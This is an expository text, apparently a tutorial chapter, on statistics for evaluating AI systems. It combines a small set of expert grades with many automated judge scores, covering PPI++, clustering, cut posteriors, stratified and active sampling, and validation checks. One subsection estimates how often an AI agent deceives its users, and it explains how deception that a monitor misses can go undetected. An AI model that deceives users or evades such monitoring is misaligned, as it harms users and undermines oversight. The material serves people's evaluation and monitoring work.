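In the running example, √W is about 0.3 points and √B about 1.8, so with 100 rounds the total standard error is about 1.8 points, the same as for PPI++. An analyst who filled in the grades only once would get a standard error of just 0.3 points and report an interval six times too narrow. *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome* (2018), which deals with missing predictors in medical models, recommends phasing out single imputation because the predictions varied so much from one imputation to the next. Nearly all the uncertainty here comes from B, so a handful of rounds would also be too few to measure it reliably.

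Multiple imputation suits an evaluator who wants many results from one dataset, such as harm rates by topic and by question length. But the imputed grades contain only the patterns in the model that produced them. If that model ignores topic, imputed harm rates will differ between topics only as much as the judge's flags do, regardless of how clinicians would grade the answers. In *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) fill in missing variables by machine learning, then use a small complete sample to remove the bias this causes. They prove that their intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, a guarantee that multiple imputation lacks.

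### Several answers to the same prompt

All these calculations have assumed that the graded answers are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 answers came from 40 prompts, with five answers to each. Answers to a dangerous question will tend to be harmful together, so they overlap in information, like judges that share their mistakes. If m answers share a prompt and the grades within a prompt correlate at r, the variance of the average grows by the factor

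1 + (m − 1)r.

With m = 5 and r = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the 200 grades carry as much information as 200/2.2, or about 91, independent grades. This raises the standard error of the clinicians' average from 2.1 to 3.1 points.

An analyst doesn't have to know r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add a term to the usual variance for every pair of answers in the same cluster. The term is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average. In the paper's real examples, the adjustment made the standard error up to three times as large.

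The PPI++ variance formula also assumes that the calibration set and the pool are independent, which is false if clinicians graded two answers to a prompt and left the other three in the pool. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) solves this by summing the deviations, graded and ungraded, within each cluster of answers to the same prompt and treating the cluster totals as the independent observations. The method also chooses λ from these totals.

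A test of the cluster-robust intervals used Japanese television news, where people and a face recognition system had both recorded whether the prime minister was on screen in 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts. Frames from the same broadcast were highly correlated (0.71). Ordinary 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true screen time in only 25 to 54% of simulated studies. The cluster-robust intervals contained it in 93 to 95%, except when people had labelled every frame in only 5% of the broadcasts. Coverage then fell to 88%, even though the labelled sample still included more than 100 broadcasts.

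An evaluation with 40 prompts has far fewer clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal approximation fail with small datasets, including clustered ones, and proposes a hierarchical Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each prompt. The bootstrap can handle clusters if it resamples whole prompts, but it also needs many prompts. Broska and Howes cover only one kind of cluster at a time, whereas medical answers may cluster both by prompt and by the clinician who graded them.

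### When automated scores swamp the expert grades

A joint model is efficient because every observation can help estimate every unknown, but this also means that a mistake in one part of the model can distort estimates in the others. With a single judge whose error rates the model estimates freely, the distortion is limited because the 10,000 scores supply only one number, the flag rate. With three or more judges, Dawid-Skene can also estimate the error rates from the judges' verdicts, and the expert grades become a small part of the data.

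In the earlier Dawid-Skene example, the model wrongly treats the errors of three identical copies of the judge as independent. All three copies flag the same 1,800 answers. If their errors were independent, this agreement would be almost impossible unless the judges were nearly always right. The model therefore fits the data best when each copy has a sensitivity and specificity of 99.8%, which makes the clinicians' 22 contradictions a very unlikely coincidence. The estimated harm rate is (1,800 + 20)/(10,000 + 200), or 17.8%, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The clinicians' grades count as only 200 of the 10,200 observations, and more judge scores would shrink the standard error without making the estimate more accurate.

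Statisticians call the influence of one part of a model on the unknowns in another part *feedback*. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) explains that with feedback, a wrong assumption in either part contaminates both. One remedy is to *cut* it. The analyst divides the model into a trusted module and a suspect one, estimates the trusted unknowns φ from the expert-graded answers only, and then uses them to interpret the judges' scores:

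cut posterior = p(φ | graded answers) × p(θ | φ, judges' scores).

In the full posterior, the first factor would also depend on the judges' scores. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) points out that the cut makes φ insensitive to errors in the second module. θ is still sensitive to those errors, as the table shows for the three identical judges.

| Analysis | Harm rate | Standard error |
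|---|---|---|
| Full joint model | 17.8% | 0.4 points |
| Cut, with φ = each judge's sensitivity and specificity | about 18% | about 0.5 points |
| Cut, with φ = harm rate for each pattern of verdicts | 10.4% | 1.8 points |
| Judges' scores down-weighted to count as 200 answers | 14.0% | 1.7 points |
| Judges' scores down-weighted to count as 10 answers | 10.4% | 2.1 points |
| Clinicians alone | 10.0% | 2.1 points |

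The first cut keeps the error rates at their correct values of 80% and 90%, but the second module still treats three identical flags as independent evidence, so the estimate hardly improves. The second cut estimates how often clinicians found harm when all three copies flagged an answer and when none did. It doesn't assume independence, and it gives the same result as the best PPI estimate. The choice of what to put in the trusted module therefore matters more than the decision to cut. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* lists this choice among the method's open difficulties, along with computation, which is harder than for an ordinary posterior.

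Cutting also has a drawback when the model is correct, because it discards real information about φ. With a single judge whose errors fit the model, estimating sensitivity and specificity from the graded answers and the harm rate only from the pool amounts to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the joint posterior. For this reason, *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) proposes criteria for choosing between the modular and the full analysis, instead of always cutting when in doubt.

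The other remedy is to *down-weight* the judges' scores by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.02 makes the 10,000 answers count as 200. In the example, this still gives an estimate of 14.0%, with an interval that excludes the clinicians' 10%. At a power of 0.001, the estimate is close to the clinicians' own, but the scores no longer add any precision. No power in between removes the false assumption, so lowering the power reduces the error only by widening the interval.

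Down-weighting is better suited to mild faults than to one this severe, and the difficulty in those milder cases is choosing the power. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) discusses how to scale the modules against each other and offers diagnostics for how sensitive the results are to joining them. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes a related compromise, *semi-modular inference*, which lets some of the feedback through. Neither a cut nor a down-weighted distribution is an ordinary posterior, so an evaluator cannot assume that its 95% intervals will contain the truth 95% of the time.

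### The probability that the harm rate is too high

A regulator may care less about the interval than about whether the harm rate exceeds a limit. Suppose the assistant must not give harmful answers more than 12% of the time. The best PPI++ estimate is 10.44%, with a standard error of 1.77 points. If we treat this as a normal distribution for the harm rate, as a Bayesian with a flat prior would, the limit is (12 − 10.44)/1.77, or 0.88, standard errors above the estimate, and the probability that the harm rate exceeds 12% is about 19%. The chain rule posterior of Hofer and colleagues gives about 23%, mainly because its weak prior moves the estimate up slightly.

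Omitting a source of uncertainty changes this probability more than the choice between those two methods does. If the graded answers came in groups of five per prompt and the variance grew by the same factor of 2.2, the probability would be 28%. Adding the 1.5 points for the clinicians' severity would raise it to 30%. With the Rogan-Gladen correction it would be 43%, or only 15% if the error rates were treated as known.

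Whether 19% is acceptable depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the harm rate is over the limit, delaying the assistant is the better choice when

p × cost of releasing an unsafe assistant > (1 − p) × cost of delaying a safe one.

If a wrong release is three times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator should delay when p is above 25%. The regulator would therefore release the assistant if p is 19% and delay it if p is 28%. Both values come from the same grades and scores, but only the second properly allows for shared prompts.

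## Choosing which outputs experts grade, and how many

If an interval is too wide to support a decision, the evaluator can pay for more expert grades or choose more carefully which outputs the experts grade. A study needs fewer expert grades if it uses the judge's scores, and also if it concentrates the expert grades on outputs where the judge's verdict leaves the most doubt.

### Known chances and inverse weights

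In two-stage sampling, the judge first scores every output, and a random draw then selects which ones the experts grade. An output's chance of selection may depend on anything the evaluator knows by then, such as the judge's score or the topic, but the evaluator must record that chance for every output, and it can't be zero. Each graded output then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of outputs it represents.

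In the earlier example, the evaluator sent clinicians 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers. Each flagged one represented 18 answers in the pool, and each unflagged one represented 82. The doubly robust estimator used these weights to recover the estimate of 10.4%.

If clinicians graded only flagged answers, where most of the harm is, the evaluator would learn nothing about the harm the judge missed. Clinicians would find that 47% of the flagged answers are harmful, and those harmful answers make up 8.5% of the pool. But the unflagged answers would have no chance of selection, so no weighting could make up for their absence. A judge that missed more harm would therefore make the assistant look safer.

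Grading whatever is convenient causes a similar problem. Suppose half of the answers are short, and 5% of the short answers and 15% of the long ones are harmful. If clinicians pick answers from a shared queue and take short ones three times as often, they will find harm in 7.5% of what they read, although the true rate is 10%. Weighting would remove the error if the evaluator had set that three-to-one ratio, but the ratio is unknown when clinicians choose for themselves.

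### How many grades a study needs

Kim gives a formula for planning the number of grades. Let n* be the number of expert grades the study would need without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and π the share of those that experts also grade. R² is the squared correlation between the expert grades and the best prediction of them from the judge's scores. The combined estimate is as precise as n* expert grades when

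1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π].

The 1 in the brackets is the variance that would remain if experts graded all N outputs, and the second term is the penalty for grading only some of them. Solving for the number of grades, n = πN, gives

n = N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²).

In Kim's example, R² is 0.7 and the target is the precision that 200 expert grades alone would give. With 2,000 judge scores, the study needs 600/9.3, or about 65, expert grades. Kim adds that an investigator who can get 100 expert grades needs only 400 judge scores. That plan slightly exceeds the target, because the formula requires only about 92 grades with 400 judge scores, or 350 judge scores with 100 grades.

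However many outputs the judge scores, the number of grades needed cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. Going from 2,000 scores to infinitely many would save only five grades. More scores help least when the judge is poor. If 100 grades would be needed without the judge, doubling the scores from 200 to 400 reduces the number of grades needed from 95 to 92 when R² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when it is 0.8. The judge in the running example has an R² of about 0.31. With 10,000 scores, halving the clinicians' standard error would take about 564 grades, compared with 800 without the judge. The minimum with any number of scores is 550.

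The evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot study. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, then 65 grades and 2,000 scores give the precision of about 126 expert grades rather than 200. A small pilot can easily be this far off. With 30 graded outputs and normally distributed scores, an observed R² of 0.7 is compatible with true values from about 0.47 to 0.85. To reach the precision of 200 expert grades, the formula requires 112 grades at the low end of that range and 34 at the high end. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range.

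### Dividing the grades between strata

*Strata* are groups of outputs that the evaluator defines before the experts start, such as topics or ranges of the judge's score. For a fixed number of grades, the combined estimate is most precise when each stratum's share is proportional to

size of the stratum × standard deviation of what the judge leaves unexplained in it.

In the running example, the judge's verdict defines two strata. Among flagged answers, 47% are harmful, so the standard deviation is 0.50. Among unflagged answers, 2.4% are harmful, so the standard deviation is 0.15. Each flagged answer should therefore be a little over three times as likely to be graded as an unflagged one.

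| How the evaluator draws 200 answers | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 36 | 164 | 1.8 points |
| Best division | 83 | 117 | 1.5 points |
| Equal division | 100 | 100 | 1.6 points |
| Mostly flagged | 180 | 20 | 2.9 points |

With the best division, about 145 grades would match 200 grades of randomly chosen answers. An equal division is nearly as good, so the evaluator does not need to know the standard deviations exactly. Sending experts mostly flagged answers is worse than having no judge, because each of the 20 unflagged answers they grade then represents 410 others.

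The gain is smaller when strata differ only in how well the judge predicts the experts. Kim considers two strata of 500 outputs each, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and a target of 200 grades. The best design needs 94 grades, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. That is about 7% fewer than the 101 or so needed when experts grade the same share of both strata. Kim contrasts the best design with one that needs 195 grades, but that one puts 150 of them in the stratum where the judge is already reliable. Kim's comparisons with equal sampling show similar reductions, up to 12.9% when the two values of R² are 0.8 and 0.1 and barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

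Survey statisticians worked out this kind of allocation long ago, and Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) applied it to PPI in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. Their method, StratPPI, computes a PPI estimate in each stratum with its own weight λ, then averages the estimates in proportion to the strata's sizes. The best allocation depends on standard deviations that are unknown before grading, so StratPPI estimates them from the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is overconfident, the allocation is less efficient, but the estimate remains valid because the evaluator still knows how many outputs came from each stratum.

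Fisch and colleagues divided three datasets into ten strata by the judge's score. Compared with using human grades alone, PPI++ narrowed the intervals for news and other summaries by about 10%, and StratPPI by up to 20%. The reductions were about 20% and up to 30% for answers with supporting documents, and about 25% and up to 35% for pictures of galaxies. For the summaries, they report that 300 human grades with StratPPI gave about the same confidence as 600 without it. An interval 20% narrower corresponds to only about 470 grades, so the doubling is probably the favourable end of the range. The coverage guarantee holds only for large samples, and if clinicians can grade only 200 answers, ten strata would have just 20 grades each.

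Lee and colleagues divide the expert grades differently for the Rogan-Gladen correction, by choosing how many truly positive and how many truly negative outputs to include. They start with a pilot of about ten of each, estimate the judge's error rates, and choose the remaining numbers to make the interval as short as possible. In the running example, the best 200 would be about 171 acceptable answers and 29 harmful ones, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for 100 of each. But a random sample, with 180 and 20, does practically as well. An evaluator cannot select answers by their true grade before anyone has graded them, so the method suits calibration sets assembled from already graded material.

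### Choosing by cost and by individual output

Kim's formula leaves the evaluator to decide how many judge scores to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best number from the prices. If experts grade outputs at random, the share they should grade is

√[(cost of a judge score/cost of an expert grade) × MSE/(Var(Y) − MSE)],

where MSE is the average squared difference between the expert grade and the judge's prediction. If the MSE is close to the variance of the expert grades or above it, the judge is not worth using in this way, and experts should grade every output in the study.

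The judge's raw flags in the running example fail this test because they are wrong on 11% of answers, giving an MSE of 0.11, while the variance of the clinicians' grades is only 0.09. Replacing each flag with 47% and each pass with 2.4% lowers the MSE to 0.064. If a judge score costs one cent and a clinician's grade costs ten dollars, clinicians should then grade about 4.7% of the answers, or one for every 21 that the judge scores, so about 4,300 scores would be enough for 200 grades.

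*Active* selection sets a separate chance of expert grading for each output. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best chance is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, capped at 1. This is the rule for strata applied to single outputs. Active selection helps only if the judge is much more reliable on some outputs than on others and the evaluator can tell which.

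They tested both rules by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. When they took the settings from comparisons between other models, active selection reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would need. In a subset containing only the easiest and hardest cases, it needed about 50%. However, the expensive rater was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model they had trained to imitate it. A cheap rater may predict another model's ratings much better than those of a panel of clinicians.

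An evaluator with no earlier data has to learn the settings first. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 200 fully graded examples to do this, and the improvement was smaller. With 100 grades, a win rate can be estimated with a typical error of 5 points, so an evaluator who needs only that precision would finish before active selection began. On a question-answering dataset with human grades, active selection was only slightly better than random selection at the best rate. A version that knew the judge's actual errors often did much better, which suggests that the main obstacle is predicting where the judge will be wrong.

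A judge that is confidently wrong can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose an answer that the judge confidently passes has a 1 in 500 chance of being graded. If clinicians find one such answer harmful, it counts as 500, which adds 5 percentage points to a harm rate estimated over 10,000 answers. The estimate is still unbiased, but most repetitions of the sampling would miss such answers and come out too low, and a few would come out far too high. Giving every output a minimum chance of being graded limits this instability.

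### Letting earlier grades steer later ones

The evaluator can also change each output's chance of being graded as grades come in. Leaderboards often do this because comparisons between closely matched systems help more in determining the ranking than comparisons between a strong system and a weak one. Rankings can still be very uncertain. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the top model's plausible ranks ranged from 1 to 29 (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

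PP-Rank weights each human comparison by the inverse of its probability of being selected at that moment, and adds judge predictions with a correction, as PPI does. In a simulation of 10,000 comparisons among ten models, the platform picked a pair at random one time in ten and otherwise picked from the five models leading at the time. In the worst case over all pairs, 90% intervals for the difference between two models contained the true difference 40% of the time when computed from unweighted human comparisons, and never when computed with ordinary PPI++. With the weights, this worst-case coverage was 88%, with or without the judge predictions.

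The unweighted methods failed because a single score per model cannot fully describe people's preferences, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the platform compares most often. Collecting more comparisons does not remove that dependence.

Adaptive selection and the judge both improved precision. Random pairs identified the best model in 38% of trials. Choosing pairs for that purpose raised the success rate to 52%, and adding judge predictions raised it to 74%. A reward model, rather than people, supplied the "human" preferences in these trials.

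Sargent and colleagues also report cost reductions of up to 53%, but these come from running cheaper models more often, with the same number of human comparisons. The largest saving required a perfect judge, and it fell to 14% with a judge at the middle of their quality scale. A good judge lets the platform compare a pair less often. However, Sargent and colleagues prove that if human preferences contain some randomness, the platform cannot let the chance of comparing a pair shrink to zero and still estimate that pair's win rate at the usual speed.

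### Why a judge rarely beats twice the data

Better selection and formulas cannot make up for a judge that is too weak. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, no unbiased method can use a judge's verdicts to make one expert grade worth more than two expert grades alone. The result requires that each output is either right or wrong, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and experts grade a uniform random sample. The judge must also agree with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right. This last condition describes a new system that is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging.

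The limit follows from counting errors. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The judge either catches or misses each wrong answer, so catches and misses total 100. Each of the judge's mistakes is either a false alarm or a miss, so false alarms and misses also total 100. The number of catches therefore equals the number of false alarms, which means exactly half of the judge's flags are correct.

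At best, the judge catches every wrong answer. It flags 200 answers, 100 of them wrong, and correctly passes the other 800. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so each expert grade is worth 1.8 grades used alone. This ratio approaches two as wrong answers become rarer, but never exceeds it. A judge that makes more mistakes than the system helps even less.

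The running example meets these conditions. Clinicians accept 90% of the assistant's answers, and the judge agrees with them on 89%. PPI with the best weight made each grade worth 1.44 grades used alone.

Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to PPI with continuous judge scores, under a similar condition. They also show that the limit rises when the judge is stronger than the system, to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. The judge can be stronger when the system is old or small, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A detailed rubric may be why the judges in SecRespond followed a security expert so closely.

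In experiments with yes-or-no scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge, it always stayed below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little, to slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a sibling model that was 5% less accurate. These models date from 2024, but newer judges raise the limit only for systems that they outperform, and there may be no such judge for the newest systems.

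Stratified sampling can exceed the limit because the experts no longer grade a uniform sample. In the running example, dividing 200 grades optimally between flagged and unflagged answers makes them worth about 380, still just under double. The gain can be much larger when harm is rare. Suppose the judge flags 1% of outputs, and 40% of the flagged outputs are harmful but only 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged ones is. Under uniform sampling, the judge makes each grade worth about 1.6. With the best division between the two strata, each grade is worth about 19. In their own data, Dorner and colleagues found that stratified PPI rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

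The factor of 19 holds only if the harm rate among unflagged outputs is as low as 1 in 10,000, which a few hundred grades cannot establish.

### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 transcripts of an AI agent and wants to know how often the agent deceives its user. An automated judge flags 1,000 of them, or 1%. Experts grade 100 flagged transcripts and find 40 real cases. They also grade 100 unflagged transcripts and find none.

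The flagged transcripts contribute 1% × 40%, or 0.4%, which is about 400 real cases. The clean sample of 100 contained no real cases, so the weighted estimate for the whole collection is also 0.4%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5%, but this is far too narrow because the formula gives the clean sample a standard error of zero. Each grade in that sample stands for 990 transcripts, so a single real case would have raised the estimate to about 1.4%.

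If the true rate among unflagged transcripts is p, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3/n, often called the *rule of three*. For 100 clean grades the limit is about 3%, so the unflagged transcripts could contain more than seven times as many real cases as the flagged ones. The table shows how the limit falls as experts grade more unflagged transcripts without finding a real case. The last column treats the figure of 400 flagged cases as exact.

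| Clean grades of unflagged transcripts | Upper limit on the rate | Hidden cases, at most | Share of real cases the judge flags, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 2,900 | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 980 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 | 57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 | 80% |

Lowering the limit to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean grades, 15 times as many as the experts have done so far. More judge scores would not help, because the judge has already passed all of these transcripts. Grading more flagged transcripts would not help either, because it would only make the 0.4% more precise.

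The experts may find deception among 3,000 unflagged transcripts even if it is rarer than the 0.1% limit. If 0.05% of the unflagged transcripts contain deception, the chance that all 3,000 are clean is only 22%. One real case would raise the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the evaluator would need more grades to bring it down again.

The judge's score can help experts find such cases sooner. An evaluator might put the 5,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores in a separate stratum and grade them more heavily. But 94,000 low-scoring transcripts remain, and showing that the rate among them is below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 clean grades. The evaluator can avoid this only by assuming that the rate falls as the score falls, as models like Theodon do when they let the rate change smoothly with the score. That assumption fails for any kind of deception that the judge does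 not detect at all.

Another way to save grades is to plant known cases of deception among the transcripts and see how many the judge flags. If the evaluator plants 29 cases and the judge flags them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 90% of similar cases. If the flagged transcripts include about 400 real cases, the judge would have missed at most about 44 others. This limit applies only to deception that resembles the planted cases, and the judge is most likely to miss the kinds that nobody thought to plant.

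## Checking the combined estimate

A combined estimate can be wrong even when the evaluator has sampled carefully and used a sound formula. The software may contain a bug, the statistical model may misdescribe the judge, or the graded answers may differ from the answers that the estimate should describe. A check that catches one of these faults can miss the others, so the evaluator has to check for each separately.

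| Question | Checks that help to answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software recover known values? | Recovery of simulated values, simulation-based calibration | Whether the model describes the real judge |
| Does the model fit these data? | Posterior predictive checks | Whether it predicts grades it has not seen |
| Is the estimate right about the target quantity? | Held-out expert grades, coverage experiments, planted outputs | Whether the experts share a blind spot |

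### Recovering known values

The simplest test of the software uses invented data. The evaluator picks a harm rate of 10% and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, simulates 200 graded answers and 10,000 judge verdicts, and checks whether the analysis returns an estimate near 10%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a judge that rewards length. Two versions of an AI tool gave people feedback on practice job interviews. The new version was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its feedback was shorter, and the judge's length bias almost exactly cancelled the gain. In one simulated study of 60 sessions, the new version was 0.08 points behind on the raw judge scores. After a PPI correction that used 15 hand-graded answers from each version, it was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. Over 60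 simulated studies, the corrected estimates averaged 1.46, close to the true difference. In more than a third of those studies, though, the correction did not change the verdict, because estimates based on 15 grades per version are noisy.

A single success or failure says little. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, point out that a correct program will sometimes miss the true value, while a faulty one whose posteriors are far too wide will seem to recover it. Their method, *simulation-based calibration*, repeats the test with many different true values. For the running example it has five steps:

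1. Draw a harm rate, a sensitivity and a specificity from the priors.
2. Use them to simulate 200 graded answers and 10,000 judge verdicts.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data and take 99 independent draws of the harm rate from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the harm rate from step 1. This count is the *rank*, and it can be anything from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat all this 1,000 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

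If the program is correct, the true harm rate is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Given the simulated data, the rate that produced them follows the posterior distribution by definition, and a correct program draws the other 99 values from that same distribution.

Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per bar, which here means 50 bars of two ranks each. If the program is correct, nearly all the bars should be between about 10 and 32 simulations high.

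The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. A U-shape, with too many ranks near 0 and 99, means the posteriors are too narrow, so the true value often lies outside nearly all the draws. Treating the judge's measured error rates as exact, the plug-in error described earlier, would produce an extreme U. In the running example, the true harm rate would then lie outside all 99 draws about two times in three, instead of two in 100. An inverted U means the posteriors are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) illustrates how spikes at the two ends can also appear when successive posterior draws resemble each other, which is a fault of the sampling rather than of the model.

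Ranks can reveal problems that coverage misses. *Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a method for estimating the parameters of an Ebola model, tested on 2,000 simulated cases. The method's intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, and the average ranks were close to the middle, but the rank histograms for at least three parameters were clearly not flat.

The standard version of the check can pass a program that ignores some or all of the data. A program that ignores all of it and returns the prior will pass, because the true value and the draws then both come from the prior. If a coding error stops the program from reading the 10,000 judge scores, it will still pass, because it computes a correct posterior from the expert grades alone. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking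 quantities that depend on the data. They find the likelihood especially useful, meaning how probable the simulated data are under a given set of values. If the program has ignored the judge scores, those scores will usually be more probable under the true values than under the draws, and the ranks will cluster at one end.

No version of the check can show whether the model describes the real judge correctly, because the simulated data come from the model. In the earlier example with three identical copies of a judge, the model wrongly treated the copies' errors as independent. The errors in the simulated data would be independent too, so the program would pass the check and then report a harm rate of 17.8% for the real data.

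### Comparing simulated data with the real data

A *posterior predictive check* can reveal this kind of mistake. The evaluator draws a harm rate and error rates from the fitted posterior, uses them to simulate a new dataset the same size as the real one, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If some feature of the real data lies far outside its range in the simulated datasets, the model does not describe that feature.

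Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, applied such checks to ratings from five dentists who had all examined the same thousands of dental X-rays for early decay. They compared real and simulated vote counts for the X-rays and for the dentists. They report that the Dawid-Skene model does not capture how such ratings are distributed, and extend it by letting some X-rays be harder to judge than others.

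The check can only detect a problem that affects the feature it compares. For the three identical judges, the fitted model reproduces the overall flag rate of 18% almost exactly, so a check of the flag rate would pass. A better feature is the number of answers that all three copies flagged and the clinicians called acceptable. The real calibration set has 18 of these. The fitted model gives each copy a specificity of 99.8%, so it would almost never produce even one.

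To check a hierarchical model, the evaluator looks at the gap between the experts' rate and the judge's rate in each cell. In the earlier example of a dangerous cell, the observed gap was +0.20 in ten graded answers, and the model pulled it down to −0.03. If the evaluator uses the model to simulate ten new graded answers for this cell many times, about 1.5% of the simulated gaps are as large as the observed one. This percentage overstates how well the model fits, because the cell's own grades had already shifted the model's estimate slightly towards them. When the evaluator refits the model without this cell, the percentage falls below 1%.

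However, the earlier one-in-seven calculation showed that one such surprise is not rare among 20 cells, so the check cannot determine whether the cell is dangerous.

### Predicting expert grades that the model has not seen

Han and colleagues also use *leave-one-out cross-validation*. The analyst removes one grade, fits the model to the rest, and records the probability the model assigns to the removed grade. After repeating this for every grade, the analyst adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. A higher total means better predictions.

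In the running example, we can compare a model that uses the judge's verdict with one that predicts the same harm rate for every answer. On average, the first gives the clinicians' actual grade a probability of 80%, and the second gives it 72% (both are geometric means, which correspond to adding logarithms). The judge's verdict therefore improves the predictions, but logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The first model gave each of the four harmful answers that the judge missed less than a 2% probability of being harmful, and these four answers account for more than a third of its total penalty.

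Such scores can also show whether making a model more complicated improves its predictions. Zhang and colleagues fitted BayesJudge to 80% of their simulated comparisons, and it predicted the other 20% better than versions that did not separately estimate either the human raters' errors or the judge's position bias.

Leaving out single answers tests how well the model predicts another answer from the same assistant. To test how well it predicts for a new assistant, the evaluator has to leave out all the grades for one assistant, predict its harm rate from the others, and compare the prediction with the rate the clinicians found. Fiedler in effect ran this test when he used labels for one AI model's biology answers to estimate another AI model's accuracy, and got 24% when the true accuracy was 77%. Leaving out single answers by the first AI model would not have revealed the error.

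This test needs far more grades than the running example provides. The 200 grades are split among four assistants, 50 each, so the harm rate estimated from clinicians' grades of the left-out assistant has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points. The test could reliably detect an error in the prediction only if it were 8 points or more, and it can be run only four times, once for each assistant.

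### The coverage experiment

Unlike the checks above, a *coverage experiment* directly tests whether 95% intervals contain the true harm rate about 95% of the time. It requires a dataset in which experts have graded every output. The evaluator computes the true harm rate from all the grades, then randomly selects 200 of them and builds the combined interval without using the rest. The evaluator repeats this 1,000 times with new random selections, and the coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true rate. The evaluator does the same for intervals from the 200 expert grades alone and from the judge alone.

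Both comparisons are necessary because 95% coverage is hard to reach even with perfect grades. When the true harm rate is 10%, the simple expert-only interval from the first section is about 8 points wide and contains the true rate only about 93% of the time. The judge-only interval is 1.5 points wide and would almost never contain it. Coverage alone is not enough, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the true rate, so the combined interval should be narrower than the expert-only one and contain the true rate at least as often.

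Small datasets can make a method look safer than it is. Suppose experts have graded only 500 outputs and the evaluator reveals 200 of the grades in each repetition. Those 200 make up so much of the dataset that their average stays unusually close to the true rate. An interval that would cover the truth 95% of the time in a large population covers it about 99% of the time here. The evaluator can avoid this by revealing only a small fraction of the grades or by drawing outputs with replacement.

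### What published experiments found

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, judge-only intervals contained the true rate far too rarely unless it was near 50%, where the simulated judges' false alarms and misses cancelled out. All the corrected methods had coverage close to the target, though the Rogan-Gladen intervals were very wide and contained the true rate too often when there were few expert grades. With a judge sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, they were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from original PPI.

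Coverage often drops in small samples. Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support tickets, using 120 tickets with known categories. In 5,000 random draws of 20 tickets, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference 88% of the time. Intervals from BCa, a common refinement of the bootstrap, contained it only 82% of the time. The test didn't use an automated judge, but a combined estimate also depends on a small graded sample, so it can have the same problem. Coverage for PPI++ was about as low with 20 grades in the protein data described earlier.

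Arawjo's software, evalstats, selects an interval method to suit the data and generally avoids the bootstrap for small samples. In 717,600 simulated analyses with 15 to 1,000 items, its coverage stayed close to 95%, with and without a correction for judge errors. The simulated experts graded randomly chosen items, as PPI requires. The corrected tests did worse in separate simulations without random selection. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades for each system or condition, and the software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

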